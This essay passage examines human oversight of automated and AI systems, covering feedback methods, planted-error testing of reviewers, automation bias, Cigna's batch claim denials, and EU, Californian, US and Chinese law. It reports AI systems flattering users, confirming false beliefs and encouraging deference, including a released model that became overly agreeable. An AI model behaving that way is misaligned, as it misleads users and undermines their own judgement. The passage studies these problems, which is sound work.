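Sharma, McCain and colleagues, from Anthropic and elsewhere, looked for similar problems in real use. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), they used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, searching for ones that might lead people to believe false things, make value judgements that weren't their own, or act against their values. In some, Claude confirmed a user's theory of persecution. In others, it wrote every message that someone sent to a romantic partner. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

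The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation. In a smaller group of conversations, harm seemed to have already happened. People in this group who had adopted false beliefs still gave better ratings than average, since users can't report harm they haven't noticed. People who had acted on Claude's words or adopted its value judgements gave much worse ratings, often because they regretted it.

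These ratings can't prove that people prefer being misled. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. Sharma and colleagues note that some users may want to defer to someone.

In a second test, the researchers checked whether this preference carries over into training. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited harmful answers of this kind, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the replies that one of Anthropic's standard reward models scored highest. This did not change the share of harmful replies much. The reward model didn't show the strong preference that the thumbs ratings suggested, but it didn't correct the problem either. The result is rough because the AI that labelled the replies was inconsistent.

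### Five ways to give feedback

Developers can use other signals besides thumbs ratings and paired choices. The costs in the table are for the complaints office, where checking a letter costs $4.

| Feedback | Cost | What it tells the developer | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Almost nothing | Whether someone liked the reply, but not why | Users who choose to click |
| Choice between two drafts | $8 if the clerk checks both | Which draft is better | The rater, among drafts the developer supplies |
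| Written correction | $4 to check the letter, plus the time to correct it | Which words or facts should change | The person who corrects it |
| Expert rubric | Hours to write, then little per letter | Which requirements the letter meets | The expert, and whoever sets the points |
| AI feedback based on written principles | Hours to write and test, then little per letter | Which draft fits the principles better, as a model interprets them | Whoever writes the principles and picks the model |

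A rubric is a list of requirements with points attached. The office might give 5 points for the right refund, 3 for a date and 1 for an apology. A charming letter with the wrong refund could then score at most 4 out of 9, below any letter with the right one. But a rubric covers only what its author thought of. If it doesn't mention promises made on the phone, a letter that ignores them can get full marks.

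With AI feedback, the developer writes principles such as "do not agree with a false claim to please the customer". A model compares two replies against these principles, and its choices replace the raters' choices in the second step of training. Outsiders can read and criticize the principles if the developer publishes them. However, a model that learned to favor flattery from human ratings may apply a principle against it leniently. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the shift to AI feedback further weakens the idea that people's feedback can reliably correct a system. It also warns that approvals by tired overseers may end up as training data.

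Developers now combine these methods. OpenAI describes starting with ideal responses written by people or existing models, then training on reward signals from several sources. Sharma and colleagues note that developers often add synthetic data generated from written specifications, but human feedback remains central.

Some of that feedback comes from paid workers, and developers increasingly want specialists. In September 2025 xAI, which makes the Grok models, laid off about 500 generalist annotators and said it would greatly expand its team of specialists. Mercor, which recruits specialists for AI developers, said the following month that it paid its experts more than $85 an hour on average. At that rate, 15 minutes of an expert's time costs about $21, so a developer has good reason to ask for a rubric it can use thousands of times instead of a verdict on one answer. Generalists are cheaper,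 but they can't easily tell whether a legal or medical answer is right, which is where a bias towards agreeable replies does the most harm.

### Do raters control anything?

Raters have influence as a group. If they chose agreeable replies 45 percent of the time instead of 55, the system in the earlier example would end up giving agreeable replies 12 percent of the time instead of 88. But one rater can't cause this change alone. Someone who makes 1,000 of 500,000 comparisons supplies 0.2 percent of the data and has no way of knowing which behaviour it changed. Under Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight, such a rater has little causal power and even less epistemic access.

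The developer chooses which replies to compare, who compares them and how much their answers count. In the invented example, doubling the weight of the thumbs signal raised the share of flattering replies from 27 to 73 percent. The reward model that Sharma and colleagues tested is real evidence that these choices matter, because it behaved differently from what one would expect from users' thumbs ratings alone.

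Developers don't fully control the result either. OpenAI chose its signals and weights and still released a model it didn't want. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped cause the problem. Users also had some effect on how the case turned out, mainly by complaining, and OpenAI later thanked those who had spoken up. In a written complaint, users can name a fault that the developer never thought to ask about, whereas with a thumbs rating they can only answer the question on the screen.

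### Asking the public

Some developers have tried to let outsiders influence the rules as well as the ratings. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. About half of the ideas in the resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's own principles. A model trained on the public's list showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well in language and mathematics. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, the company said it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights.

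In its first account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI mentioned plans for "broader, democratic feedback" on how ChatGPT behaves by default. In August 2025 the company reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to judge sample answers and compared their views with its written rules. The participants largely agreed with the rules, and OpenAI changed some of the rules they disagreed with.

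Both exercises gave people a say over general principles, which they can't get by submitting one rating among hundreds of thousands. They also produced reasons and wording that others could argue about. But a sample of 1,000 people can't speak for the 500 million who were using ChatGPT each week in April 2025, and pooling votes, like pooling ratings, can hide the views of a minority with a lot at stake. In both cases the company chose whom to ask and which answers to adopt.

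## Testing whether the overseer makes a difference

A clerk who corrects machine-drafted letters can still leave customers no better off, because some of her changes may introduce errors. To find out what she adds, the office has to compare the letters it sent with the system's original drafts, which is easy if the software keeps them all.

Suppose she checks all 1,000 letters. Twenty contain a serious error, and she fixes 12 of them. She also changes 18 sound letters and spoils 4 of those, for example by refusing a refund the firm owes.

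errors after review = errors before − errors fixed + errors introduced = 20 − 12 + 4 = 12.

From the clerk's catch rate of 60 percent, a manager would expect 8 errors to remain, but 12 do. Her work prevents 8 errors, which avoids $4,000 of loss at $500 each. Her 1,000 checks also cost $4,000, at $4 each, so the firm gains nothing instead of the $2,000 it expected from a clerk with this catch rate.

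Only the 30 letters she changed differ between the two versions. A second person can score both versions of those 30 against the records in a few hours, preferably without knowing which version is hers. This comparison doesn't reveal the 8 errors she missed, so the office needs another method to estimate her catch rate.

One week is too short for a firm conclusion. If her changes were as likely to spoil a letter as to fix one, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would occur about 8 percent of the time. After four such weeks, with 48 errors fixed and 16 introduced, the office could be 95 percent confident that she reduces errors by 4 to 12 a week.

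The comparison also misses her influence on the drafts themselves. If her reports lead someone to correct the standing instructions, she has less to fix. But engineers may test the system less carefully because they know someone reads the letters. To measure these effects, the firm would have to compare whole offices with and without a reviewer over several months.

### What overrides, timings and signatures can reveal

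Many firms have only the records their software keeps by default, such as how often the overseer changes something. These three clerks each change 30 of the 1,000 letters, an override rate of 3 percent.

| What the clerk does | Errors fixed | Errors introduced | Errors that reach customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks letters against the records | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Improves greetings | 0 | 0 | 20 |
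| Applies a rule she has misunderstood | 3 | 10 | 27 |

A low override rate may also result from management's orders. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, describes a company whose algorithm predicted how many days of care patients would need after an injury or illness. In 2023 the company set a target of keeping patients' stays within 1 percent of the prediction, and staff who missed it risked discipline. If staff could lose their jobs for disagreeing with the algorithm, an outsider can't judge its accuracy from how closely they follow it.

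Override rates are more useful for comparing people. If two clerks get random shares of the same queue and one changes ten times as many letters, someone should find out why. A very short time per case can show that a clerk didn't properly check a letter, but a long time doesn't prove that she did, since she may have left it open while doing something else. A signed approval helps an investigator identify who is responsible for the letter, but it doesn't show that that person read it.

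### Doctors who signed in batches

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how doctors at the US health insurer Cigna signed its denials of claims. An algorithm called PXDX, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, checked whether a patient's diagnosis was on Cigna's list of acceptable reasons for a test or treatment. If it wasn't, the claim went to a company doctor for denial. Former employees said the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one said it took 10 seconds to sign 50.

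Internal records showed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in that time, which would take 40 hours at the average pace and about six years of full-time work at the clerk's pace of six minutes per claim.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to pay routine claims faster, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, the company disputes the 1.2-second figure. It says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

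Even if the figure is right, the denials may have been correct. A policy may exclude a test for a given diagnosis, and a computer can match the two without help. But in that case the doctor contributed little except a signature. The with-and-without test requires knowing how many claims the doctors decided to pay after the algorithm had marked them for denial, and ProPublica didn't report that number.

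Appeals expose some mistakes. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed when Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, and an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. But Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal PXDX denials, and those with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. In the dispute over the algorithm that predicted days of care, the often-quoted 90 percent error rate is actually the share of appeals that succeeded, as HEALTH CARE un-covered explains. Only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed.

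Patients sued Cigna in 2023, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case go ahead. The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The judge held that this wording doesn't mean an algorithm can decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At that stage he had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so he made no finding about what the doctors did. He dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits and ruled that three of the six patients couldn't challenge PXDX because it hadn't handled their claims. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the patients asked on 30 October 2026 to represent a class of 3 million members. The central question of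 whether the reviews were lawful is still open.

### Planting errors

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to give the overseer errors that the office already knows about. Airports do this with a system called Threat Image Projection, which many countries require. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe how it inserts a picture of a gun or an explosive into the X-ray image of a traveller's bag. Screeners who spot the threat learn at once that it was artificial. Those whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training. (Anthropic's test with dangerous commands applied the same idea to approval prompts.)

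The complaints office could proceed as follows.

1. Collect serious errors from past letters and imitate them in the same proportions. For example, someone could take a correct letter that refunds a broken kettle and make it refuse because of the 45-day limit. A $6,000 refund for a kettle would be too easy to spot and would inflate the result.
2. Attach the altered letters to copies of closed complaints, with new names and matching order records, and mix them into the normal queue at random.
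3. Have the software block these letters and any refunds that go with them, whatever the clerk decides. She will miss some, so her decision can't be the safeguard.
4. Tell staff that the office plants errors and what it will do with the results, but not when the errors will appear. A clerk who discovers a secret test may reasonably stop trusting her manager.
5. Show the clerk each planted error after she has made her decision, and record her catch rate separately for sums, deadlines, addresses and so on.

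If the true catch rate is about 60 percent, the number needed to estimate it within ten points, with 95 percent confidence, is

n = 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.10² ≈ 92.

An estimate within 20 points needs only 23 planted letters. Checking 92 extra letters takes about nine hours and costs only $368. But if the office planted all 92 in one week, about 10 percent of the letters would be bad instead of the usual 2 percent, and the clerk would probably find a larger share of them than she normally does. Planting eight a week for twelve weeks would distort her work much less.

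### Why people miss rare errors

The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked people to search images for a target. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) recounts. Later experiments found the same pattern among trained radiologists and airport security officers, whose real targets are rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the rate in North American breast screening at three or four cancers per 1,000 women.

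People miss rare targets partly because they stop looking sooner. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare, and they are quicker to answer that no target is present. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses mainly to lapses of attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

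The clerk's catch rate may therefore fall as the system improves, but customers would still usually gain. If the number of bad drafts dropped from 20 to 10, her catch rate would have to fall from 60 percent to below 20 percent before more errors reached customers than do now.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) reports that Wolfe's team tried seven ways to make people better at finding rare targets, including slowing their responses and having them search in pairs. In the only one that worked, the team interrupted the search with short bursts of images in which targets were common, and told people after each answer whether they had been right. This method also produced more false alarms.

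Becker and colleagues tested whether scattered planted targets would work as well as bursts. They had 102 students look for a letter T among similar shapes in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained one. Adding 50 displays with feedback helped the students find more of the real targets, whether the extra displays came in one burst or one at a time, as planted errors do. False alarms stayed below about 2 percent. In a second experiment, people looked for both T and O and improved mainly on the letter the researchers planted more often. Eye tracking suggested that people were looking more at shapes that resembled the planted target, rather than searching more thoroughly.

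If letters work the same way, an office that plants only wrong sums may get a clerk who is better at spotting wrong sums but no better at spotting a stranger's address. Her measured catch rate would hold only while the planting continues, because the planted errors help keep her alert. But finding a T takes about three seconds, and checking a letter takes six minutes of reading and comparing, so the size of the effect could be quite different. In medicine, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) reports that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

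### When experts see a wrong answer

Unlike people searching for a T, who get no advice, the clerk always sees the system's answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) on how such advice affects experts. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, after seeing a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI system. The researchers had actually chosen the suggested ratings, making the first 10 correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

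| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. At these rates, inexperienced readers would be right on about 62 percent of the last 40 mammograms and very experienced readers on about 71 percent. The invented advice alone was right on 70 percent. By the with-and-without test, inexperienced readers therefore made the results worse and the most experienced barely improved them. The figures don't show how the radiologists would have done with no advice. Real systems may also be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, and readers in a clinic know that a patient depends on them.

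Similar experiments have had similar results. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) cites one in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even when the researchers had told them the system was unreliable. In another, an AI assistant improved pathologists' overall performance but misled them on hard cases.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked radiologists in training why they had revised their first reading after seeing the AI's output. When they changed the rating, they cited something they had overlooked and the AI had pointed out about as often as they cited trusting the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, they mainly cited trust in the AI. A reviewer who feels surer after seeing the machine's answer may therefore not have checked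 anything further.

### What the usual remedies achieve

A common proposal is to have the machine explain its answers. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. An explanation probably helps only if it makes the answer easier to check. If the machine tells the clerk "This order is outside the refund period", she has a reason to agree, but she needs to see the delivery date in the order record to compare it with the refund period herself.

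A forced delay before answering is easy to build, but it did not eliminate the rare-target effect in the work by Wolfe's team. A delay of 30 seconds per letter would take up more than eight hours of the office's time a week, and the clerk could wait out each delay without checking the letter.

Delay looks somewhat better as a defence against bad advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) made some people wait for an AI's answer, some ask for it and some decide before seeing it. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with showing the answer and an explanation. The benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. People also gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a manager who chose software by user satisfaction would tend to reject the more effective versions.

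If the clerk decides before seeing the draft, the software can also record her own answer, the machine's answer and the final one, so the office can see whether she moves towards the correct answer or only towards the machine's. She just needs to read the complaint and the order record and enter "refund, $64" before opening the draft. If this adds a minute a letter, it costs $667 a week, so it pays only if it prevents at least 1.3 more errors a week. She would have to catch about 67 percent of errors instead of 60, or spoil fewer good letters.

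A second reader costs much more. If another clerk caught 60 percent of the errors the first one missed, rechecking all 1,000 letters would prevent 4.8 errors, worth $2,400, at a cost of $4,000. Rechecking only the 100 risky letters, which contain half of the errors, would prevent $1,200 of losses for $400. These figures hold only if the two clerks don't overlook the same things and the second introduces no errors. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether using two searchers reduces the rare-target effect.

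Rewards may help too. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately with unequal rewards than with equal ones, though a target's frequency had a stronger effect than its reward. An office that paid a bonus for each error found would also have to count the correct letters its clerks spoil while looking for errors.

A single office will struggle to test these remedies on its own staff. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement in the catch rate from 60 to 70 percent, it would need about 350 planted errors with the remedy and 350 without. At eight planted errors a week, that would take more than a year and a half. Several offices with the same system could pool their results, or the vendor could run the experiment for all of them.

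## What the law accepts as human control

The law often requires a person to take part but seldom requires her to improve the result, so a clerk who prevents no errors may still satisfy it. How much she has to do depends on whether a court is asking if a person made a decision, such as refusing a refund, or created a work, such as a text or picture. The answers can differ for the same letter. A clerk who compares a machine's draft refusal with the order record and sends it unchanged has made the decision but hasn't written the letter. She has written the letter but left the decision to the machine if she rewrites every sentence without checking whether the firm owes the refund.

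### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. A firm may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorizes them, or if the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

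The word "solely" seems to let a firm easily avoid the rule by having someone approve whatever the machine recommends. The leading case on this is *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), from the CJEU, the EU's highest court. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it disclosed her score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

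The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case said a low score almost always led the bank to refuse. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would escape the rules, and the bank couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA calculated it. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a firm can break it even if nobody complains.

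The judgment doesn't specify how strong the reliance has to be, and a high rate of agreement is a poor test. In the complaints office, 98 percent of the drafts are sound, so even a perfect reviewer would follow the machine 98 percent of the time. A better test would be what she looked at and whether she could have decided otherwise. European data protection authorities take roughly this approach in their guidelines on Article 22, which don't count a token gesture as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A clerk who can't open the order record would probably fail that test. The United Kingdom has since written a similar test into its version of the law, which treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement".

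Article 22 may change. The European Commission has proposed amendments that would replace the general ban with easier conditions for automated decisions, according to AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels. But *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop that change. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that the member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026. They must still negotiate with the European Parliament, which hasn't adopted a position, so the existing Article 22 remains in force.

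### What the AI Act demands of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is about the design of a system rather than a single decision. It covers "high-risk" AI, which includes systems used in hiring, education, credit scoring and access to public benefits. Under the wording reproduced by activeMind.legal, a law firm, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people who oversee it to do certain things, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must be able to

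- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop it safely.

The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must build in oversight tools where feasible and tell the deployer, the organization that uses the system, which other measures to take. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a list. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some uses in policing, migration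 and border control.

These requirements cover many of the conditions for control in the philosophical accounts, including knowledge of the system and the power to change the result. They do less to address the causes of human error. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address the design and context that cause automation bias. In the complaints office, the vendor could display a warning about over-reliance on every screen, but the firm decides whether the clerk has six minutes or 30 seconds for each letter, and whether it pays her a bonus for speed.

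Awareness is also a modest goal, since clinicians in the chest X-ray experiment described earlier followed wrong advice despite a warning. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so an office could give its clerk every tool on the list without ever finding out whether her oversight improves the results.

For now, no firm has to meet these requirements. The AI Act originally applied most high-risk duties from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, as Cooley, a law firm, notes, less than a week before the old deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

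- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment, education, migration and essential services;
- 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law.

### California's rule on dismissals

On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act". From 1 July 2027 an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that "primarily relies" on a system's output must have a person corroborate it, according to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*. If the reviewer can't, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. The employer must also give the employee written notice that it relied on the system.

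This duty is more specific than having the power to override the output, because the reviewer has to find support for it before the employer can act. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that examines timecards and identifies an employee as chronically absent. If the reviewer finds in the personnel file that the absences were protected leave, the employer can't dismiss the employee based on that output.

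The same example shows a weakness in the law, which lets the reviewer corroborate the output with the data the system used or with other evidence. The timecards would confirm that the employee was absent, so a reviewer who checked nothing else could approve the dismissal in good faith. The law also does not define "primarily relies", which gives employers a reason to describe the machine's score as one factor among several.

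Enforcement may matter as much as wording. Earlier versions would have let workers sue for damages, but CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), in its summary of the final law, mentions enforcement only by the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review of a dismissal takes three hours at $40 an hour, it costs $120, so an employer who considers only that penalty saves money by skipping the review whenever the chance of a penalty is below 24 percent. Courts can also order other relief, so the real risk is higher.

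Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. It would have covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion, and required notice before employers used such systems. He objected that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" even on businesses with "the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). He agreed that unregulated systems can harm workers, but wanted rules aimed at particular abuses.

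### How the rules apply to the complaint letters

Most of the office's letters would fall outside all three texts, even if the office did business in both Europe and California.

| Text | Does it apply to routine refund letters? | A similar use that it would probably cover |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably not. Refusing to refund a $64 kettle rarely affects anyone as seriously as refusing a loan, although a lawyer could argue that withholding money the firm owes has a legal effect. | Rejecting large insurance claims with no real human review |
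| AI Act, Article 14 | No. Retail complaints aren't among the high-risk uses. | Software that evaluates the clerk's performance, from December 2027 |
| California's SB 947 | No. It protects employees, not customers. | Dismissing the clerk mainly because of an AI-generated score, from July 2027 |

The clerk may therefore have more protection from automated decisions than the customers she writes to. If the office tests her with planted errors and has software score the results, it should have someone look at the letters behind the score before disciplining her.

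Suppose the office did decide large insurance claims and relied on the contract exception in Article 22. It would first have to show that automation was necessary, which is difficult if clerks decided the same claims a year earlier. It would then have to give a human review only to customers who asked for one. If 50 of 1,000 customers asked and each review took 15 minutes, the reviews would take 12.5 hours, while checking every letter at six minutes each would take 100 hours. Review on request takes less time only if most customers don't ask, as Cigna expected of its patients, and those who don't ask get no review even if the decision was wrong.

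### Prompts, choices and edits in US copyright

Under US copyright law, someone can be fully responsible for a letter without being its author, because copyright protects only what a human being has expressed. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office, which registers works, explained how it applies this rule to AI in the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*.

| What the person did | What copyright can cover |
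|---|---|
| Wrote prompts | Perhaps the text of the prompts, but not what the machine made from them |
| Picked one output | Nothing in that output |
| Selected and arranged several outputs | The selection and arrangement, if creative enough, but not each output |
| Edited an output | The person's own changes, if creative enough |
| Supplied a drawing or text that remains recognizable in the output | The part that she supplied |

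The Office argues that prompts convey ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, while the system determines how to express them. It gave an image generator a long prompt for a photo of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt didn't mention the cat's breed, colouring or pose, so the system filled those in, and it also gave the cat a human hand. The same prompt can produce many different pictures, and the Office compares repeatedly revising a prompt to rolling dice again. It bases its conclusion on the systems generally available at the time and accepts that future ones might give users enough control.

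The picture-copying experiment described earlier gives this argument mixed support. Some participants' prompts were reworded before they reached the image generator, but other participants got closer to the target by adding description, which suggests that a prompt can convey more than a bare idea. The experiment can't settle whether that amounts to authorship, which is a legal judgement.

The US Copyright Office can register some parts of a work and exclude others, as it did with the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*. Kris Kashtanova wrote the text and made the pictures with Midjourney, an image generator. In February 2023 the Office limited the registration to the text and the selection and arrangement of words and pictures. It excluded the individual pictures, even though Kashtanova described a long process of prompting and revising. Copying the whole comic would probably infringe the copyright,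 but taking a single picture would not.

Even a single picture can qualify with enough selection and arrangement. The Office first refused to register "A Single Piece of American Cheese", a portrait of a woman with spaghetti hair and a slice of cheese melting on her head. Kent Keirsey, head of the software company Invoke, had made it by repeatedly choosing an area, generating new content for it and keeping what he liked. The Office registered the work in January 2025, after he submitted a video of the process showing about 35 such edits. As with the comic, the registration covers how he selected, coordinated and arranged the AI-generated material, not the material itself.

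*Thaler v. Perlmutter* is one of the two best-known court cases in this area. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler had named his machine as the sole author of a picture. A federal appeals court ruled against him in March 2025, holding that the Copyright Act requires a human author. It didn't consider whether Thaler himself was the author, because he had given up that argument, so the case leaves open how much a person must contribute. In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal, which leaves the ruling in place without endorsing its reasoning.

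*Allen v. Perlmutter* concerns how much human control copyright requires. Jason Allen won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair with a picture, *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*. He says he entered at least 624 prompts into Midjourney to make it, then edited the result with other software. The Copyright Office wanted him to disclaim the part that Midjourney had generated. He refused, the Office denied registration, and he sued in September 2024. By early 2026 both sides had asked the federal court in Colorado to decide the case without a trial, and it hadn't yet ruled.

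US copyright doesn't reward effort by itself, though Allen's effort makes his claim sympathetic. If someone generated 624 unrelated pictures and chose the best without error, it would be about three standard deviations better than the average. Choosing it would take excellent taste, but under the Office's approach it wouldn't make the chooser the picture's author. By the same reasoning, a clerk who picks the best of 16 drafts has no copyright in it. The clerk who rewrote the letter to Ms Barlow might have copyright in her own wording, though a short letter made up mostly of facts leaves little to protect. The difference between choosing and rewriting would matter more to a firm whose advertisements a competitor could copy.

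### Chinese courts and the record of the work

In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court was more willing to treat prompting as authorship. A man named Li had used Stable Diffusion, another image generator, to make a portrait of a young woman, and a blogger published it without his permission. The court found that Li's choice and ordering of prompts and his adjustments to the settings reflected his own aesthetic judgement. It treated him as the author and ordered the blogger to apologise and pay him 500 yuan, about $70.

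A court in Zhangjiagang, in eastern China, later rejected a designer's claim to pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs that she had generated with Midjourney. It found that her prompts were too simple to show an original contribution and that she couldn't produce adequate records of how she had developed the pictures. The Beijing Internet Court itself rejected another claim in 2025 because the claimant had only reconstructed the creative process afterwards.

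These decisions may be consistent, since Li could show what he had chosen and changed, while the others couldn't. They differ from the US Copyright Office's position, because a Chinese court may accept sufficiently detailed prompts and settings as authorship. They bind only the parties. In both countries, though, anyone who wants to claim AI-assisted work should keep the prompts, intermediate versions and edits. Keirsey's video probably helped him more than a signed statement that he had been in control.

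### Text that needs no label

Since August 2026, Article 50(4) of the AI Act has required anyone who publishes AI-generated text "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest" to disclose that AI produced it. Publishers are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it.

The Act doesn't define how thorough this review must be, so someone who reads an article in 30 seconds and accepts responsibility for it might satisfy the wording. A December 2025 draft of the EU's voluntary code of practice on labelling would have asked publishers to record who was responsible, how they organized the review and when they approved the final version. Such records could prove that someone approved the text, but not that anyone checked its claims.

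The complaint letters need no label either way, because the office sends them privately. But if a machine wrote a notice for the firm's website warning that a kettle may catch fire, the firm would have to label it or have someone review it and take responsibility for it. For a safety warning, the firm should have someone do that even if it adds a label.

Even a careful reviewer can't see everything that shaped an article. In newsroom interviews, Yu and colleagues found that journalists remain formally responsible for articles whose sources an AI tool has already filtered. They note that the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights body, wants editorial oversight of the process as well as the finished text. The labelling exemption still has a reasonable purpose, since newspaper readers may care more about who is responsible for an article than about what software wrote its first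 draft. But review that removes the need for a label in Europe wouldn't by itself give a publisher US copyright in the wording.

### Who takes the blame

The best-known case against oversight rules is legal scholar Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Some restricted fully automated decisions, while others required that officials keep their discretion or that human input be "meaningful". Green argued that all of them depend on people overseeing algorithms in ways that the evidence suggests they can't do reliably. He also argued that the policies can cause harm, because a promise of oversight makes it easier to introduce a flawed or controversial system and gives agencies and vendors a way to avoid responsibility. The economist Johannes Walter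 told the IAPP, for its article *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room led operators to think a valve had closed, when it showed only that the plant had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts still put much of the blame on the operators.

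A human overseer can also be at fault without being the only one at fault. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a video on her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. Federal investigators blamed her inattention but also criticized Uber's safety culture and its failure to supervise its drivers. The clerk in the complaints office could similarly take the blame, even without a court case. A manager will find it easy to blame her if the office's records show her name beside every wrong refusal but not the 30 seconds she had to read each one.

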